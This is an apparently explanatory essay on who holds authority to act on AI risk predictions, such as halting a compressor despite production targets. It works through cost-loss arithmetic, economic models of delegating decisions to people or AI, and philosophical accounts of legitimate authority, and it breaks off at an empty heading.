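# Who may act on an AI prediction: authority to override production targets for safety

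## From a prediction to a permitted action

Factories, hospitals and utilities use AI systems to estimate the chance that something will go wrong, such as a machine breaking down during a shift or a patient developing sepsis. Someone has to act on the estimate to prevent the harm, and acting often means producing less or missing a deadline. A production target is any goal for output, schedule, service or release date that managers hold people to. Whether a nurse or shift supervisor may set aside a target because of a predicted harm depends on law, contracts, company policy and habit, as well as on the quality of the prediction.

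### Prediction, recommendation, decision and action

A prediction is an estimate, usually a probability, of whether a stated event will happen within a stated time, such as a 5% chance that a compressor will fail before the shift ends. A recommendation is an action that a person or system proposes because of a prediction, such as shutting the compressor down. A decision is the choice to adopt or reject that proposal, and the action is what then physically happens to the machine.

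Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make nearly the same distinction for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks as well as producing text. In their example, an agent that rejects a credit applicant and records the refusal raises different legal questions and risks from a model that only scores the applicant. They want controls to tighten at each step from prediction to execution, though they present the scheme as their own working vocabulary, not settled usage.

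In practice, the steps from prediction to permitted action merge. One example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concerns Durham Constabulary, an English police force. In 2017 it began using a tool to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This can happen without any change to the rules. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists it as one way authorisation fails, in which a recommendation becomes operational by default because nobody makes explicit the move from assessing the recommendation to committing to it.

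### What a warning can lead to

A warning about a machine can trigger anything from a line in a log to an empty building. For a compressor the options, in rising order of cost, look roughly like this:

| Action | What happens at the plant | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The software logs the estimate | Almost nothing |
| Notify | The shift supervisor gets a message | A few minutes of attention |
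| Inspect | A technician checks vibration, oil and temperature | Labour, and some output if the technician has to open the machine |
| Slow down | The operator runs the compressor at reduced load | Part of the shift's output |
| Stop | The operator shuts the compressor down | All of its output, plus the restart |
| Evacuate | Everyone leaves the building | The output of the whole site |

This order is typical but not fixed. An inspection that requires stripping the machine costs as much as a stop. Notification also has a drawback, because people who receive many warnings start to ignore them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites earlier work on sepsis alerts, where even a few bad predictions could make clinicians tired of the alerts.

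Permission to take one of these actions does not include permission to take the next. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that authority in research teams of people and AI agents applies to particular actions, so a participant whose role is to criticise may find a problem but have no power to stop the work. They suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to reverse.

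That seems sensible, but applying it in a plant rather than a laboratory takes care. Stopping a compressor is costly but usually reversible. Letting it run costs nothing today but may wreck it irreversibly. A rule based only on cost would make it harder to stop the compressor than to keep it running, even though running it is riskier. Restarting is a separate decision, so stop authority (the power to halt an activity) and restart authority (the power to let it resume) need not belong to the same person.

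### Two meanings of "override"

Writers on AI oversight mostly use "override" to mean setting aside what a system predicts or recommends (a model override). The EDPS uses the word this way when it warns against assuming that human operators always have real authority to depart from a system's suggestions. Safety managers who talk of overriding the schedule mean something different, which is setting aside a production target for the sake of safety (a target override).

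Staff at the compressor can override the production target without overriding the model, or the reverse. A supervisor who shuts the machine down because she believes the model's 5% warning overrides only the target. If she dismisses the warning and keeps the machine running, she overrides only the model. An engineer who hears a knocking sound and stops the machine, although the model puts the risk near zero and recommends running on, overrides both. A policy that "staff may override the system" therefore leaves it largely unclear whether they may miss the day's quota.

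### Who decides, who explains, who pays

A decision right is the recognised power to choose an action on an organisation's behalf. Written rules give formal authority, but someone else may have real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. A person can also advise on a decision without having the right to make it. When Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

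Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and face its consequences, inside the organisation or outside it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* holds that the person who authorises an action must be able to see the relevant uncertainty and have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action, so a signature alone is not enough to make them accountable in a useful sense. The person who has to explain a decision may lack the power to change it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines what workers need from AI at work, describes an arrangement in which the system made the consequential decision and staff had to explain it to customers. One participant mentioned a weekly visit from someone who checked that staff were following the system properly.

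Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm or be punished for it, is narrower than accountability. A supervisor may have to answer to the plant manager for a lost shift, while only the company is liable to a worker whom the compressor injures.

A use of authority is legitimate if it is rightful, or if the people it affects accept it as rightful. Legitimacy can vary independently of everything described above. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that employees may have to follow recommendations they distrust, or may trust a system's advice without accepting that it has any right to direct them. In their example, an AI system recommends how to divide up work. Under one arrangement, a manager decides whether to adopt the recommendations and staff can question them. Under another, the recommendations become default assignments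 and employees must justify any departure. The software is the same in both, but it has more authority in the second because someone changed the rules for using it.

### A compressor with a 5% chance of failing

Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance that a compressor will fail during the current shift. A failure would cost $20 million, while a stop that prevents it would cost $0.4 million in lost output and restart work. This example uses invented figures and assumes for now that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the shifts it rates at 5% would include a failure if nobody intervened.

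Write *p* for the probability of failure, *L* for the loss and *C* for the cost of the stop. Carrying on costs *pL* on average, here 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. Stopping costs *C*, which is $0.4 million whatever happens. Stopping is cheaper whenever *C* is less than *pL*, that is, whenever

*p* > *C* / *L* = 0.4 / 20 = 2%.

The break-even probability is 2%, above which stopping costs less than carrying on. At 5% the supervisor should stop, which saves an expected $0.6 million.

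Weather forecasters call this comparison the cost-loss model, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) cites a use of it from 1922. *GenCast* (2023) applies the same rule to an AI weather model, for users ranging from those who act on a small chance of a severe event to those who wait until the forecast probability is high. Maintenance engineers use it too. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) has the same ratio as the compressor example, with a missed failure costing 50 times as much as a false alarm. It compares a standard model, which flags a machine only when the predicted chance of failure passes 50%, with a version that tries every threshold from 1% to 99% to find the cheapest. A 50% threshold would be far too high for the compressor. At a 49% chance of failure, the plant would keep running, accepting an expected loss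 of $9.8 million to save $0.4 million.

The calculation assumes that a stop always prevents the failure, and it leaves out cheaper actions. If a stop prevented only half of the failures, the break-even probability would double to 4%, and stopping at 5% would still be right, though barely. Leaving out cheaper actions matters more. Suppose that, for $20,000, a technician could determine with certainty whether the compressor was about to fail, during the shift and before any damage. Inspecting first and stopping only if the fault was there would cost $40,000 on average ($20,000 for the check plus a 5% chance of a $0.4 million stop), a tenth of the cost of an immediate stop. The case for stopping immediately therefore holds when no such check exists or there is no time for it.

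### Why the right decision looks wrong afterwards

If the same warning comes up 20 times, stopping every time costs $8 million. Carrying on every time leads to one failure on average, which costs $20 million, so stopping saves an expected $12 million. But about 19 of the 20 stops prevent nothing, because the compressor would have got through the shift anyway.

A manager who never stops the machine can also look very good. If the 20 warnings are independent and each has a 5% chance of ending in a failure when ignored, the chance of no failures is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In that case, the manager who ignored every warning has an unbroken machine and $8 million more output than a cautious colleague. There is also about a 26% chance of two or more failures, which would cost at least $40 million.

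Roulston and Smith apply the same arithmetic to Aesop's shepherd boy. When six villagers run to help, they each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. A wolf takes about three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so the boy should call whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. As many as 90% of his calls could then be false alarms. In the fable, the villagers lost patience when around 67% were false. Roulston and Smith stress that even perfect probability forecasts produce false alarms.

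The right number of needless stops is even higher for a firm that worries more about ruinous losses than average ones. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes on about one day in 30 and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. With the forecasting system in his example, average losses are lowest when warnings go out on 8% of the days without the hazard, but minimizing very large total losses requires warnings on 23% of those days.

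People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed 692 participants a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. Participants rated the same decision clearly worse after a failure, even if they said that outcomes should not count. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found the same pattern with a similar story. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The effect may not be as large in a plant, because a needless stop is much less serious than a death. But people would probably still judge a supervisor more harshly for a stop that proved needless, and more favourably for continuing production when nothing went wrong.

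One response is to warn less often. Roulston and Smith model people who comply less as needless warnings pile up. In their simplest version, when protection costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold for a warning rises from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. They say that little is known about how compliance falls. For rare events with very impatient users, the gain from a higher threshold is below 5%. At the compressor, a 58% threshold would rule out every warning based on a 5% probability.

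A weather service has little choice because it cannot order the public to act, but a plant can order its staff to. In the same model, if people comply with every warning, the best threshold drops back to *C*/*L*, which is 2% in the example. An employer can move towards that by agreeing beforehand who may stop the machine and at what probability, and by judging the stop on what that person knew at the time. The strictest version is a pre-agreed trigger, a threshold at which a named action must follow. Without such an arrangement, a supervisor who stops at 5% will usually have to defend the output lost by stopping a sound compressor, and will have a strong reason not to stop the next time.

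### If the 5% is wrong

The reasoning so far assumes a calibrated model. Suppose the compressor actually fails on only 1% of the shifts with a predicted risk of 5%. Carrying on then costs $0.2 million per shift on average, so 20 stops would spend $8 million to avoid $4 million of expected loss. The supervisor would be wrong to stop, even though she followed the rule. Underestimating the risk is worse. If the predicted risk is 1% when the true risk is 5%, no warning passes the threshold, and each such shift costs the plant an average of $0.6 million more than a stop would have.

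Many errors do no harm. If the true figure is 3% or 10%, stopping is still right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the general rule that a wrong probability does harm exactly when it and the true one call for different actions. For this compressor, the model must reliably place each shift on the correct side of 2%, but its accuracy between 30% and 60% hardly matters.

It is hard to check whether a predicted 5% risk of failure per shift is accurate. Twenty shifts would pass without a failure about 36% of the time if the true risk were 5%, and about 82% of the time if it were 1%, so a clean run of 20 is weak evidence of whether the model overstates the risk. It would take 59 shifts without a failure before a true 5% began to look implausible by the usual statistical standard, and if the 5% was right, running those shifts would wreck about three compressors. If somebody stops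 the machine instead, nobody may ever observe what would have happened otherwise, a problem that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* raises about decisions of many kinds. Engineers can recover part of the answer by opening the machine after each stop and looking for the fault, but this lengthens the stop, so somebody also needs the authority to order it.

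The 2% also depends on two dollar amounts that somebody chose. If a failure could injure people, part of the $20 million is a price put on their injuries, which a production manager and a maintenance crew might set differently. Even when everyone agrees on the probability and the costs, the calculation doesn't determine who may order a shutdown. The operator at the panel can reach the switch first. The shift supervisor is responsible for the day's output. The plant manager knows which customer is waiting but may be asleep. The engineers could set up the software to shut down the compressor without anyone's approval.

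## Economic models of who should decide

The operator probably knows most about the compressor, but the company bears most of the loss if the machine fails. Economists have modelled this kind of split for decades. A company that keeps decisions at the top often makes them without knowing enough, but if it delegates them, the person deciding may put their own interests ahead of the company's.

### Formal and real authority

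The standard model comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). A principal (here, a plant manager) and an agent (a shift supervisor) have to choose among several projects, which in this case are possible responses to a warning about the compressor. At first neither knows what any project would yield. Each can put effort into finding out, and then learns either everything or nothing. Some projects are so bad that a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than guess.

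A manager with formal authority who has learned the facts picks the response he prefers, whatever the supervisor proposes. If he hasn't learned them, he does best to approve her proposal, so she has real authority even though he signs the order.

Who holds the formal right to decide also affects how hard people investigate. Let *E* be the chance that the manager learns the facts and *b* the supervisor's benefit from her own preferred response. If the manager can overrule her, her findings matter only when he hasn't learned the facts, so finding the answer is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to her. If she has the right to decide, her findings always matter. When she finds nothing, she sometimes ends up with his preferred response, which is worth only a fraction *β* of *b* to her, so finding the answer is worth (1 − *βE*)*b*. That is at least as much as before, so she investigates harder when the decision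 is hers, but the manager loses control.

Even if the manager keeps the formal right to decide, overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole show that a company may do best to give managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because overloaded managers interfere less and their subordinates then show more initiative. They also find that managers check proposals less carefully when time is short. A warning about the current shift leaves very little time, so a manager who must approve the response will probably accept the first proposal he receives.

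The information that reaches a manager first may now come from software. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can gain real authority by selecting the options managers see and framing the trade-offs, even though managers keep the formal sign-off. Zheng and colleagues point out that this sign-off means little unless managers can ask for more checks before giving it. Overload is again a problem when people oversee software, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or error.

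The manager's right to overrule can also discourage the supervisor from sharing information. Suppose she has noticed something that would make his investigation easier. In the model, she gains from telling him only if *β* is greater than her chance of finding the answer herself. If *β* is 0.5 and she finds the answer more than half the time, she does better to keep quiet, because a well-informed manager would overrule her more often. A supervisor who expects the manager to order production to continue would have the same reason to say little about an odd vibration.

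Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal can reverse the action later, but at a cost. At the plant, the supervisor could stop the compressor on her own authority, and the manager could order a restart. Because a restart is costly, he would order one only when the stop looked badly mistaken, so she would keep much of her reason to investigate.

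In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole note that delegation can lead an agent to investigate less. An agent who already knows of a comfortable option that is bad for the principal may simply take it once given the right to decide. For a supervisor judged on output, that option could be to keep the machine running. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling the option out in advance or giving the principal a veto in stated circumstances. A pre-agreed trigger rules it out by forbidding anyone to run the machine above a stated risk.

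### Giving the decision to a person or to an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by having an AI investigate in place of the principal. The company first gives authority over the final decision to either the AI or a person. The person then chooses how much effort to make. The one without authority reports its findings to the other, which makes the decision.

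The model needs a few quantities:

- *E* is the chance that the AI learns the payoffs of all the options, and everyone knows *E*.
- *e* is the person's effort, measured as the chance that she learns them. It costs her *g*(*e*), which rises ever more steeply.
- *B* is what the company gains from its preferred option, and *b* is what the person gains from hers.
- *α* is the fraction of *B* that the company gets from the person's preferred option, and *β* is the fraction of *b* that she gets from the company's.

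If *α* and *β* are both 1, the company and the AI have the same preferred option, so the AI always picks that option when it learns the payoffs.

When the person decides, she uses her own findings if she has any and otherwise accepts the AI's choice. The company expects

*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

When the AI decides, it uses the person's findings only if it has learned nothing itself, and the company expects

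*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The person raises her effort until a little more of it would cost her as much as it brings in. Write *e*₁ for her effort when she decides, *e*₂ for her effort when the AI decides, and *g*′ for the cost of a little more effort. Then

*g*′(*e*₁) = (1 − *Eβ*)*b* and *g*′(*e*₂) = (1 − *E*)*b*.

These are the supervisor's two incentives from the earlier model, with the AI replacing the manager. Since *β* is at most 1, *e*₁ is at least as large as *e*₂. Athey and colleagues say that the person under AI authority is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". A more reliable AI reduces effort under both arrangements.

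Setting the company's two payoffs side by side and cancelling what they share, AI authority is better when

(1 − *E*)*αe*₂ ≥ (*α* − *E*)*e*₁.

If *E* is at least *α*, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the AI should always decide. The person's interests are then so far from the company's that no amount of extra effort makes up for it. If *E* is below *α*, dividing through gives

(1 − *E*) / (1 − *E*/*α*) ≥ *e*₁ / *e*₂.

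The left-hand side grows as the AI becomes more reliable and as the person's choices suit the company less. The right-hand side is the extra effort the company gets by letting her decide.

For example, if *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2, *b* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, effort is 1 − 0.5*E* when the person decides and 1 − *E* when the AI decides.

| | *E* = 0.6 | *E* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort if the person decides | 0.70 | 0.65 |
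| Effort if the AI decides | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| (1 − *E*) / (1 − *E*/*α*) | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Ratio of efforts | 1.75 | 2.17 |
| Company's payoff if the person decides | 0.740*B* | 0.765*B* |
| Company's payoff if the AI decides | 0.728*B* | 0.772*B* |

The ranking of the arrangements reverses at *E* = 2/3. The choice between them makes little difference near that point, where the better one outperforms the other by less than 2% at both reliabilities in the table.

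The working paper also gives a version of the condition for the cost functions *g*(*e*) = *e*^(1+*γ*)/(1 + *γ*), but it inverts both the ratio and the exponent on the right-hand side. It prints ((1 − *E*)/(1 − *Eβ*))^*γ*, whereas the effort conditions give ((1 − *Eβ*)/(1 − *E*))^(1/*γ*). The printed expression never exceeds 1 and the left-hand side is never below 1, so the condition would always favour AI authority, even at *E* = 0.6 in the table. The mistake also reverses a conclusion. When *γ* is high, effort barely responds to incentives, so the company loses little by taking the decision away from the person, yet the working paper favours AI authority as long as *γ* is not too high.

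In the worked case, the company would do even better without an AI. The person would then investigate until she was certain, and the company would get 0.8*B*, more than any payoff in the table. *E* would have to be above 0.75 for an AI with the final say to beat that, and above 0.8 for an AI that only advised.

This result depends heavily on numbers chosen for convenience. Few supervisors working alone at night find every fault. If *b* falls to 0.5, the supervisor alone finds the answer half the time and the company gets 0.4*B*. Adding an AI with *E* = 0.6 raises that to 0.67*B* if she still decides. So whether a mediocre warning system helps or harms depends on how carefully people were checking before the company installed it.

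Athey and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by making its AI less reliable, or by biasing it towards choices the person dislikes, because the person then works harder to pre-empt it. For a warning system, lower reliability could mean tolerating missed faults to keep people alert. This can be the best choice in the model because only average payoffs are considered, but plant managers worried about rare disasters would have good reason to refuse.

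Some evidence supports the drop in effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés in a pre-registered experiment. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with a weaker one. Reviewing résumés is very different from running a compressor, and the experiment is evidence about effort more than about who should hold the final decision. There is little research on that question. *From Automation to Augmentation*, a review by Espinal Maya (2026), found that only 14 of its 120 papers dealt directly with decision authority.

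The assumption that the AI's objective matches the company's is also optimistic. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's stated objective to an employment contract, which can never cover every situation, and concludes that mistakes in such objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. A maintenance model trained on repair bills and lost output would not account for injuries unless its designers had assigned them a cost. The buyer may be unable to correct such an omission. Park points out that companies using commercial language models cannot undo the value judgements that vendors trained into the models, though the companies' managers remain responsible for the decisions.

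*E* also changes as engineers retrain a model or a machine ages. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore proposes adjusting an AI's authority continually as evidence accumulates. In the worked case, the AI would get the decision once *E* passed two thirds and lose it if *E* fell back below that level. Evidence about *E* would accumulate slowly for rare failures.

### The manager's own break-even probability

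In these models, *α* and *β* stand for everything that might make two people disagree. For a stop decision, we can work out where some of that disagreement comes from. The company's break-even probability for the compressor was 2%, because a stop would cost $0.4 million and a failure $20 million. But the manager who decides bears only some share of each cost, through his bonus, standing and prospects.

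Suppose that he bears 10% of the cost of a stop and 1% of the cost of a failure. A stop costs him $40,000 and a failure $200,000, so his own break-even probability is

40,000 / 200,000 = 20%.

In general, his figure is the company's figure multiplied by his share of the stopping cost and divided by his share of the failure cost. Here, his figure is 20%, ten times the company's 2%.

At a predicted risk of 5%, stopping costs him $40,000 and carrying on costs him $10,000 on average. He carries on, which leaves the company $0.6 million worse off on average than if he had stopped. At 19% he still carries on, so the company saves $0.4 million but faces an expected loss of $3.8 million. He may believe the model and have done the sums correctly. Better calibration would not change his decision, because he and the company agree about the probability.

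If the manager bears the same share of the stopping cost and the failure cost, his threshold returns to 2%, whatever that share is. Raising his share of the failure cost to 10% would mean charging him $2 million after a failure, which few managers could pay. Lowering his share of the stopping cost to 1% is more practical. Stopping then costs him $4,000, while continuing at a 5% chance of failure still costs him $10,000 on average, so he stops.

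The company could go further and promise that nobody will lose anything by stopping. If the manager still bears 1% of a failure, his threshold then drops to zero. He should stop the machine at any risk at all, and the company would pay for a lot of stops that it didn't want. At a risk of 0.1%, for example, it would spend $0.4 million to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. This may still be better than the 20% threshold. A stop at 1% wastes $0.2 million on average, while carrying on at 5% wastes $0.6 million, so the company could afford up to three stops at 1% for each 5% warning that the manager would otherwise have ignored.

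A manager on a flat salary who bears neither cost has no break-even probability of his own, so he has no financial reason to follow the company's 2% or to depart from it.

### Output is measured and care is not

A manager is likely to bear a larger share of the loss from reduced output than of the loss from neglecting a machine, because lost output appears in the daily figures, while neglect may not show for years. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure one part of the work but not another. In one example, a production worker must both turn out goods and look after a machine, and may abuse or neglect the machine if paid by the piece.

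In their model, people divide a limited amount of attention between tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention from the others. When the employer can measure output exactly and care not at all, the best reward for an extra hour spent on output is

the value of that hour − (the value of an hour of care × the hours of care that it displaces).

Suppose an hour spent on output is worth $100 to the company, an hour of care is worth $150, and each extra hour on output displaces half an hour of care. The reward for an extra hour on output should then be $25, which is the $100 it produces minus the $75 of care it displaces. If it displaces a full hour of care, the formula gives −$50. Workers could respond to a negative reward by hiding output, so in practice the company should pay no output bonus.

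Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs where the unmeasured part is essential and competes with the measured part for the worker's attention. The best contract for these jobs is a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk. This result depends on their assumption that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. If a crew would neglect the compressor even on a fixed wage, removing the bonus would reduce output without improving the compressor's care.

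A contractor who owns the compressor bears the whole cost of wrecking it, so he may be too cautious if he bears only part of the cost of lost output. If he bore half the stopping cost and all of the failure cost, his break-even probability would be 1%. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore recommend strong output incentives for people who own the assets they use and weak ones for employees. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. This evidence fits the theory, but it comes from restaurants, where little depends on a decision to shut down.

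A company can also split the job between two workers. In their model, it does best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other worker the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. A plant could pay the production manager for output and give an engineer on a flat salary the authority to stop production. But every stop the engineer orders would still cut the production manager's bonus, so he would have a reason to pressure her.

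Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that each task should be the responsibility of just one person. Anyone whose income depends on a task wants compensation for the risk, so sharing the task between two workers means paying for that risk twice. This conclusion may not apply to letting several people stop a machine, because the model treats the two workers' attention as interchangeable and does not account for a second person noticing what the first one missed.

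### What the models leave out

Both authority models treat doing nothing as harmless, with a payoff of zero. But doing nothing about the compressor means leaving it running, at an expected cost of $1 million. If nobody has learned anything beyond the warning, the models' cautious choice is to leave things as they are, which is the wrong choice at a 5% risk. A plant needs a rule for what happens when nobody knows enough to decide, and the models don't provide one.

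These models also have only two levels, and Aghion and Tirole leave longer hierarchies to later research. In a plant, a request to stop may have to pass a supervisor, a plant manager and someone at head office, each with a different threshold. If all of them must agree, the highest threshold governs, so one manager with a 20% threshold can block a stop that two colleagues would approve at 2%. If any of them can stop the machine alone, the lowest threshold governs.

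These models account for fear only when it is expressed as a monetary cost. Suppose the manager thinks that stopping carries a 5% chance of losing a job worth $400,000 to him. That adds $20,000 to his cost of stopping and raises his threshold for stopping from 20% to 30%. People who are afraid of their boss rarely have such figures, and they may avoid asking for the prediction at all. The models also leave out the possibility of being punished for raising a concern.

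The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, because it includes only payoffs to the company and its staff. Even a manager whose interests match the company's will ignore damage that the company doesn't pay for. If a failure would also cost the neighbours $20 million, the break-even probability for everyone together is 0.4 / 40, or 1%. At a risk of 1.5%, the company would still gain by running the compressor, and the neighbours would have no say.

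## When acting on a prediction is legitimate

A break-even probability shows which choice costs least on average, but not whether a company has the right to impose that choice on its neighbours, on the crew beside the compressor, or on a driver predicted to be too tired to finish his shift. Compliance doesn't establish that right either, because people may resist a legitimate order or obey an illegitimate one.

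Philosophers distinguish normative authority, a right to direct others, from de facto authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with merits such as accuracy and fairness. They add that much research on fair machine learning proposes statistical tests for using a power fairly without addressing whether anyone should have it. Surveying a plant's crew about a rule for stopping production, and testing the model behind it, would not establish who was entitled to set the rule.

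### Authority about facts and authority over people

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An accurate model has at most theoretical authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts a definition that makes even this authority relative, because an authority must know substantially more than a particular person about a particular subject at a particular time. The compressor model might be an authority on bearing failures for a new operator, but not for an engineer who has just opened the machine.

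A calibrated prediction of a 5% risk gives the supervisor a reason to believe that the compressor may fail. But nobody has to stop it because of the prediction until someone has weighed the losses and someone with the authority has given an order. Similarly, a physician who doubts a sepsis alert passed on by a nurse may be wrong about the patient, but he isn't disobeying the software. If engineers connect the model to an automatic shutdown, the practical authority belongs to whoever decided that a predicted risk above 2% should stop the machine.

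### Raz's test, applied to a stop

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone can be justified in submitting to another person's will. Under his "service conception", authority has to serve the people under it. Its orders should rest on reasons that already apply to them, and it is justified if they are likely to comply better with those reasons by treating its orders as binding than by relying on their own judgement. They then follow an order in place of their own weighing of the reasons, rather than treating it as one more reason to weigh. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* notes that he applied the same conditions to all practical authority, which would include a supervisor's.

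An operator beside the compressor already has reasons to avoid injury, protect her colleagues and look after the machine. If her supervisor has a reliable model and she can only listen to the machine, she'll probably serve those aims better by following his stop orders. Many of the stops will be needless, but that doesn't make the orders illegitimate, because legitimacy depends on how well she does by following them in general. If she second-guessed each order on a hunch, she would lose most of the benefit.

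An order to keep running is harder to justify than an order to stop. If a failure could injure the crew, their reasons to avoid injury may outweigh any reason they have to protect the day's output. A supervisor could then have legitimate authority to order a stop at a 5% risk, but none to make people work beside the machine at that risk. His authority also weakens when the operator knows more than he does, such as when she hears a knock that the sensors miss. The philosopher Robert Wolff went further and claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) sets his argument against Raz's. Wolff's objection matters most to the operator when she is ordered to keep running, since she risks little by obeying an order to stop.

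Raz's theory also requires that an authority be able to communicate its orders, and that people be able to tell what an order requires without weighing the reasons again, as *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) explains. "Stop above 2%" meets the second requirement, but "stop if it is unsafe" doesn't, because the operator still has to weigh the reasons. People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. This condition is hard to meet at the compressor because a crew can't check a 5% risk from a few shifts' experience, so someone has to show them the evidence for the model.

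A weakness of the test is that it rewards competence without settling who should be in charge. If the compressor's manufacturer had the best model in the industry, the crew might do best by obeying the manufacturer, but that wouldn't entitle the manufacturer to run their shift. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly argues that the test fails to capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate. The objection is weaker in an emergency, since few people would want the crew to ignore a visiting technician who shouted that the casing was about to burst.

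### Predictions about machines and predictions about people

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make the best-known case against decisions driven by predictive accuracy. They object to any system that uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual in order to make a decision about that person. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight consequential ones, including tools that predict reoffending, job performance and child maltreatment. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before critics have to prove harm. The abstract of the 2024 version makes the milder claim that the systems fail on their own terms.

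Their definition excludes the compressor because it isn't a person. It covers a fatigue model if the model predicts that a particular driver will have a dangerous lapse later in the shift and a dispatcher takes him off the road. It doesn't cover a camera that detects a driver who is already asleep, because the camera doesn't predict anything.

Several of their seven objections still apply to machines:

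- **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** Higher bail, set because of a predicted risk of reoffending, can itself make reoffending more likely. Repeated stops and restarts could likewise wear out a compressor, and a driver sent home tired may crash his own car.
- **Developers often predict a substitute for what matters.** Arrests stand in for crimes, and in a plant, replaced parts may stand in for failures even when some of the parts were sound.
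- **The training data may not match the place of use.** One hospital model learned that asthma patients had a low risk of readmission, because they were more likely to receive intensive care. A compressor with an unusually careful crew could look safe for the same reason, until the crew changed.
- **Some outcomes resist prediction.** Wang and colleagues aim this objection at social outcomes, which they contrast with relatively deterministic physical systems, so it is weaker for a compressor.

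The other three depend on there being people who can be treated unfairly, object or adapt. One is unequal errors between groups. If two groups have different underlying risks, a calibrated model generally can't give them equal rates of false alarms. Suppose a model rates every driver's chance of a lapse at either 50% or 5%, and the dispatcher removes everyone rated at 50%. That removes 400 of 1,000 drivers on the night shift and 100 of 1,000 on the day shift. Among drivers who would have had no lapse, 200 of 770 (26%) lose their shift at night, compared with 50 of 905 (under 6%) by day. A night driver who would have been fine is therefore nearly five times as likely to lose work. The same imbalance could occur between two makes of compressor, but machines can't be treated unfairly.

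Drivers also need a way to challenge errors, which requires access to their data, an explanation and someone to review the case. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to do this in any of the eight systems, and noted that providing one would use up much of the promised saving. Finally, people change their behaviour to suit a model. A driver might misreport his sleep. A compressor can't misreport its condition, but a crew under pressure for output could move the compressor's sensor.

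The case against the whole category is weaker than the individual objections. Wang and colleagues picked the eight systems for their importance, and they had only partial or circumstantial evidence for more than half of the 56 pairings of system and objection. They also accept that burdens need more justification than opportunities, and that more is needed when the consequences are severe or the person has little choice. Paying a driver for the shift he loses would therefore remove part of the objection to standing him down. A fixed limit on driving hours would avoid predictions about individuals, but it would not stop a driver who had slept badly and was still within the limit.

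### Explanation when there is no time to explain

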